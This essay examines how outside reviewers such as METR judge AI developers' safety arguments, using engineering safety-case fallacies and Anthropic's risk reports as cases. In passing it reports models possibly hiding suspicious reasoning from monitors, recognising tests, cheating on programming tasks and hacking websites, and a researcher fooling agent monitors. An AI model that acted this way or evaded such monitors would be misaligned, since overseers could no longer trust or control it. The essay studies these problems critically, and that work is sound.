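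Conditions work only if people can follow them and somebody checks that they do. The pesticides committee called 2,4,5-T safe when used as directed, but farm workers often couldn't follow the directions. Requiring an operator to be present all night would be no better than premise 3 if the company still sent everyone home at midnight.

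## How do outside reviewers judge AI developers' safety claims?

People who doubt an AI company's safety report usually can't check its premises directly, because the company holds the model, the test results and its staff's messages about them. Since 2025, Anthropic has let an outside group read some of this material and publish its opinion of the company's arguments. The group lists each flaw it found and how much it mattered, so readers can work out which flaws took expertise or private access to find.

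### From test scores to arguments

In industries that use safety cases, a company usually has to convince a regulator before it can run a reactor or change how aircraft fly. AI developers have mostly assessed their own models, and at first they published test scores with little argument. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety. They concluded that their models were not too dangerous, even though the models often did well on tests of dangerous abilities. He also thought the companies had not tried hard enough to get the models' best performance, and had published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

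Readers don't need to know biology to follow the main criticism. If a model scores well on a test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the score looks like evidence of danger, and the company should give readers a reason to think otherwise.

Anthropic published a fuller argument later that year, in a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic (2025) asked for two reviews, one from its own staff and one from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a trial of "a potential future accountability process". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under a policy of publishing such reports every three to six months. These reports answer part of Stein-Perlman's criticism because they contain an argument that other people can challenge.

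A reviewer can check a safety argument's structure (whether the claims would establish the conclusion if they were all true), its evidence, the inferences from the evidence to each claim, and its scope. Structure and scope take the least expertise to check. For example, one conclusion in the February report covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Evidence is harder for outsiders to check because they often can't see it.

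### Fallacies in engineering safety cases

Engineers have had decades of practice at writing safety cases, and their arguments still contain elementary mistakes. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for such mistakes in three public safety cases for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). They chose these from the eight they found because people without expert knowledge of the field could analyse them. Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked reasoning that looked faulty, and then agreed on which objections were right. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

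| Safety case | Flaws reviewer A found | Flaws reviewer B found | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing Europe's airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Several of the flaws had little to do with aviation. In the first safety case, the claim that there was enough evidence that the flight crews' training was well designed had four supporting premises. Three were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training works. Both reviewers noticed that the case for the whole airspace relied on each region being safe, but didn't cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

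The two reviewers found surprisingly few of the same flaws. In the first safety case, 15 of the 29 flaws were the same bad inference, repeated. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A marked it only a few times. If it counts once, there are 15 flaws, and it is the only one both reviewers found. Reviewer A, who had more experience with logic, found a greater variety of flaws. So a reader may not need to know about aircraft to find flaws in a safety case, but practice in reasoning probably helps, and a single reader is likely to miss a lot.

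The study doesn't provide hit rates or false-alarm rates, because the only answer key was the two reviewers' agreement. The reviewers dropped one objection to the Swiss waste store after discussing it, and other engineers might have persuaded them to drop more. Greenwell and colleagues planned an experiment in which students and engineers would review a mix of good and bad safety arguments. That experiment could have measured both rates.

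They also listed 33 fallacies for reviewers to check, from circular arguments to false precision. The list leaves out wishful thinking, since safety cases don't openly argue that a system is safe because someone wants it to be. But wishful thinking can still shape a whole safety case, and a reader may not be able to tell from the text. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case, for example, assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Ten years later, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that people still reviewed these arguments by hand, which required expensive expertise.

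### A survey of 16 employees

One section of Anthropic's February report is about AI that automates research and development. Such AI could speed up technology so much that it upset the balance of power between countries, or, if it had dangerous goals, it could cause people to lose control. The argument about Opus 4.6 has roughly three premises:

1. Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research and isn't very close to doing so.
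2. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so a model that can't automate AI research can't yet automate other dangerous research either.
3. A model that can't fully automate research in these fields poses very little risk of this kind.

Therefore the risk is very low.

Premise 1 needed good evidence, but Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top of the scale on most tasks in one research set. For another set, Anthropic had decided beforehand that only a score below 0.6 would rule out the model being as good as an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. So the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

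The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" thought the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, explains that the lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have given the same summary. Replacing one junior researcher is much easier than automating a whole field, so a 40% chance of the first would not mean a 40% chance of catastrophe. But answers that allow any chance below 50% are weak support for the conclusion that the risk is "very low".

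Five of the 16 had also chosen a different answer at first. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the other 11, so nobody would have found out if any of them had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

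One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one didn't say.

METR also objected to the other premises. It thought premise 2 was probably true, but Anthropic had given no argument for it. Premise 3 does not account for AI that automates most of the work. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the research direction.

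### Which flaws could a lay reader have found?

METR counted nine flaws in its original review. It called flaws significant if they created real uncertainty about a claim, and minor if they were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

| Flaw | METR's rating | What a reader needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could speed up research greatly without fully automating it | Significant | The public report |
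| Nothing shows that AI research is an early proxy for other fields | Significant | The public report |
| The survey can't tell a 1% chance from a 49% chance | Significant | The public report, which mentions the 50% line, though not the list of answers |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | The public report |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | A second public document, published with the model |
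| Employees may be bad at judging what AI can do | Significant | Experience with similar surveys |
| The wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | The private questionnaire |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant | Private correspondence |
| The public report left out the word "modest" | Minor | The private questionnaire |

A careful reader could have found five of the nine flaws in public documents, including three of the five significant ones. The objection to premise 3 resembles an objection to the chlorine report, that a tank may leak in other ways. A reader needs no knowledge of AI to see that the survey lumps together very different probabilities. But METR's staff, who found these flaws, assess AI for a living. The mock jurors who noticed how a study had been done but didn't recognise its faults might have read "over 50% probability" without seeing a problem.

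Doubting the employees' judgment took more experience, because a lay reader would reasonably assume that people who use a model every day know what it can do. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by about 19%. This result is a good reason to give the survey less weight. It is not a reason to think the survey understated the risk, because the programmers had overestimated the tools.

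Employees could easily guess from the survey's wording which answer Anthropic expected, a problem that only someone with the questionnaire could notice. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and labelled the key table as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Most of these flaws would be easy to fix. METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and an extra answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and restore the word "modest", so it prepared an updated review that omitted those two flaws.

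### Rejecting the argument but not the conclusion

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR had also tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

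METR was in the position of a councillor who finds the engineer's report unsound but believes the tank is safe because an inspector passed it last spring. METR's other evidence was quite strong. Suppose a reader had thought there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 could automate such a field, and an 80% chance that someone would have shown this publicly by May if it could. Hearing nothing by then would lower the 10% to about 2% (0.02/0.92).

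However, this kind of evidence becomes available only after a company has released the model, too late to inform that decision. It is never available for a model that the public doesn't use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had such a model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. An argument as weak as the one about Opus 4.6 would be much more worrying for Model 2, because outsiders couldn't also rely on evidence from months of public use.

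METR's ratings are also easy to misread. METR calls a flaw critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. It found no critical flaws because outside evidence gave it other reasons to accept the conclusion, so someone who saw only the ratings might think the argument had nearly succeeded. METR explained that without this evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some flaws critical if the answers were not good enough.

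### Three reviews compared

METR had reviewed two earlier Anthropic reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own inside an organisation, such as tampering with safety research.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of the argument | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Good enough overall, with some overconfident claims | Agrees |
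| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Several weak claims | Agrees, but would be less confident without weeks of public use |
| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Inadequate | Agrees, because of other evidence |

METR accepted the conclusion every time but relied more and more on evidence from outside the report. One likely reason is that the models improved faster than the tests. Opus 4 failed complex tasks that could be used as evidence in the 2025 argument, but by 2026 it was harder to find tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do.

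METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how private questions can lead a developer to revise its safety claims. AI models often write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring software can search this text for signs of bad intentions. But if training punishes a model for writing suspicious thoughts, it may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders could not have discovered this just by reading the argument, even if they were skilled at logic.

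An earlier draft of the same review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had changed its report in response. A reader who sees only the remaining issues may therefore underestimate how much the reviewers contributed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) focuses on behavioural tests. Anthropic had put Opus 4.6 in artificial situations where it could misbehave, and found no sign of dangerous long-term goals. METR objected that the model might recognise these situations as tests, which would make its good behaviour weak evidence of how it acts elsewhere. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of its attempts at one set of long programming tasks. Anthropic's assessment had missed some bad behaviours that METR knew about, so METR suspected it had missed others.

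Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment in the report, on whether the model could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks, had problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This was reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

The March review also discussed the survey of 16 employees, but got one detail wrong. METR wrote that all five people who first gave a worrying answer changed it after the follow-up, but by May it had learned that one of them had never directly answered. Even a reviewer with private access may have to rely on the developer's account until it asks the right question.

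### What the reviewers couldn't check or publish

In 2025, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. Anthropic answered, but METR couldn't publish the answers. METR then arranged to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, to check whether the company was misrepresenting anything. By the time of the review it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. The public has to trust METR about all of this, so people still have to defer when a reviewer has private access, but partly to the reviewer instead of the company.

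Anthropic could also have vetoed the publication of METR's 2026 reviews. It didn't, and the only change it obtained was to the wording of one minor issue in March, to protect information about how it trains its models. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. That makes the veto much less harmful than a secret one, but a reviewer who wants to be invited back might still soften a criticism. METR has said it wants to limit the company's control to removing sensitive information.

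METR had better terms for a different project the same spring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and see private evidence. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report, as METR (2026) explained when announcing it. METR also assessed the risk itself instead of reviewing someone else's assessment, which makes an assessor less likely to overlook a danger that the developer never mentioned.

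One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Such a test is far better evidence than an opinion about whether the monitoring sounds adequate.

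Reviewers can also lack expertise. METR did not look deeply into whether AI research is an early proxy for other fields, because it lacks expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. METR was therefore a lay assessor of that premise. It responded sensibly by asking Anthropic for an explicit argument and saying it was "uncertain" whether the claim about automation was enough to show that the risk was low.

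METR also did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic listed filters that block dangerous answers among its protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in August that from May 2025 until April 2026 the filters had not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Checking the logic of the February argument wouldn't have revealed this without also checking whether the filters were on.

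Outside reviewers have started to examine developers' safety claims about biology. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) examines Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the model can't replace or greatly speed up expert researchers who work on chemical or biological weapons. The reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

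### Reading a report without private access

Anthropic's August 2026 report had no outside review of this kind, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, went through the report's 186 pages in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). He is not a layperson, but he had only the published text and found several claims hard to evaluate as an outsider.

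Almost anyone could have made some of Mowshowitz's best objections. The report's argument depended partly on Anthropic noticing if its models started to behave very badly. Mowshowitz replied that in one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after a similar failure at OpenAI. He was checking a premise against past events, as Feynman did with his list of failed rockets.

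Mowshowitz also objected to the report's list of eight ways in which a model might cause a catastrophe. Guarding against all eight does not rule out a catastrophe from a ninth. This objection weakens the report's argument even though it doesn't identify another danger. He still agreed with Anthropic's overall rating, which the company had raised from "very low" to "low".

*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* expresses the hope that more people will get into the habit of reading these reports and saying whether they agree. Greenwell's two reviewers each found flaws that the other missed, which suggests that more readers would help. But more readers can't make up for missing evidence, and none could have discovered the unanswered survey question.

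### What the rules ask of auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

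The deadline has little force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal notes no penalties for missing the date. The companies also have to hire their auditors before they know exactly what standards to meet, because the control standards aren't due until January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

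Monitoring a model's safety could include judging the company's argument that the model is safe, but these descriptions don't require it. An auditor could watch for incidents and check that the internal team exists without asking whether a survey of 16 people supports a conclusion of "very low".

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. A yearly audit of a whole company is suited to checking whether the company did what the law and its own policies require. METR's reviews were instead meant to judge whether specific arguments about specific models were good.

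Suppose a company's policy requires a staff survey before each release. A compliance auditor would check that the survey took place and that the company kept the answers, and Anthropic's survey would probably pass. The survey would fail if the auditor instead judged whether the answers support the conclusion. Both kinds of audit are useful, and a compliance audit is better suited to discovering that filters were off for eleven months, which examining the reasoning would not reveal.

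Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments should require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and disclose the results. An outside evaluator may not read the evidence carefully, though. The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off work without reading the reports. A stricter rule could require evaluators to state publicly, for each main claim, whether the evidence supports it and whether they believe it for some other reason.
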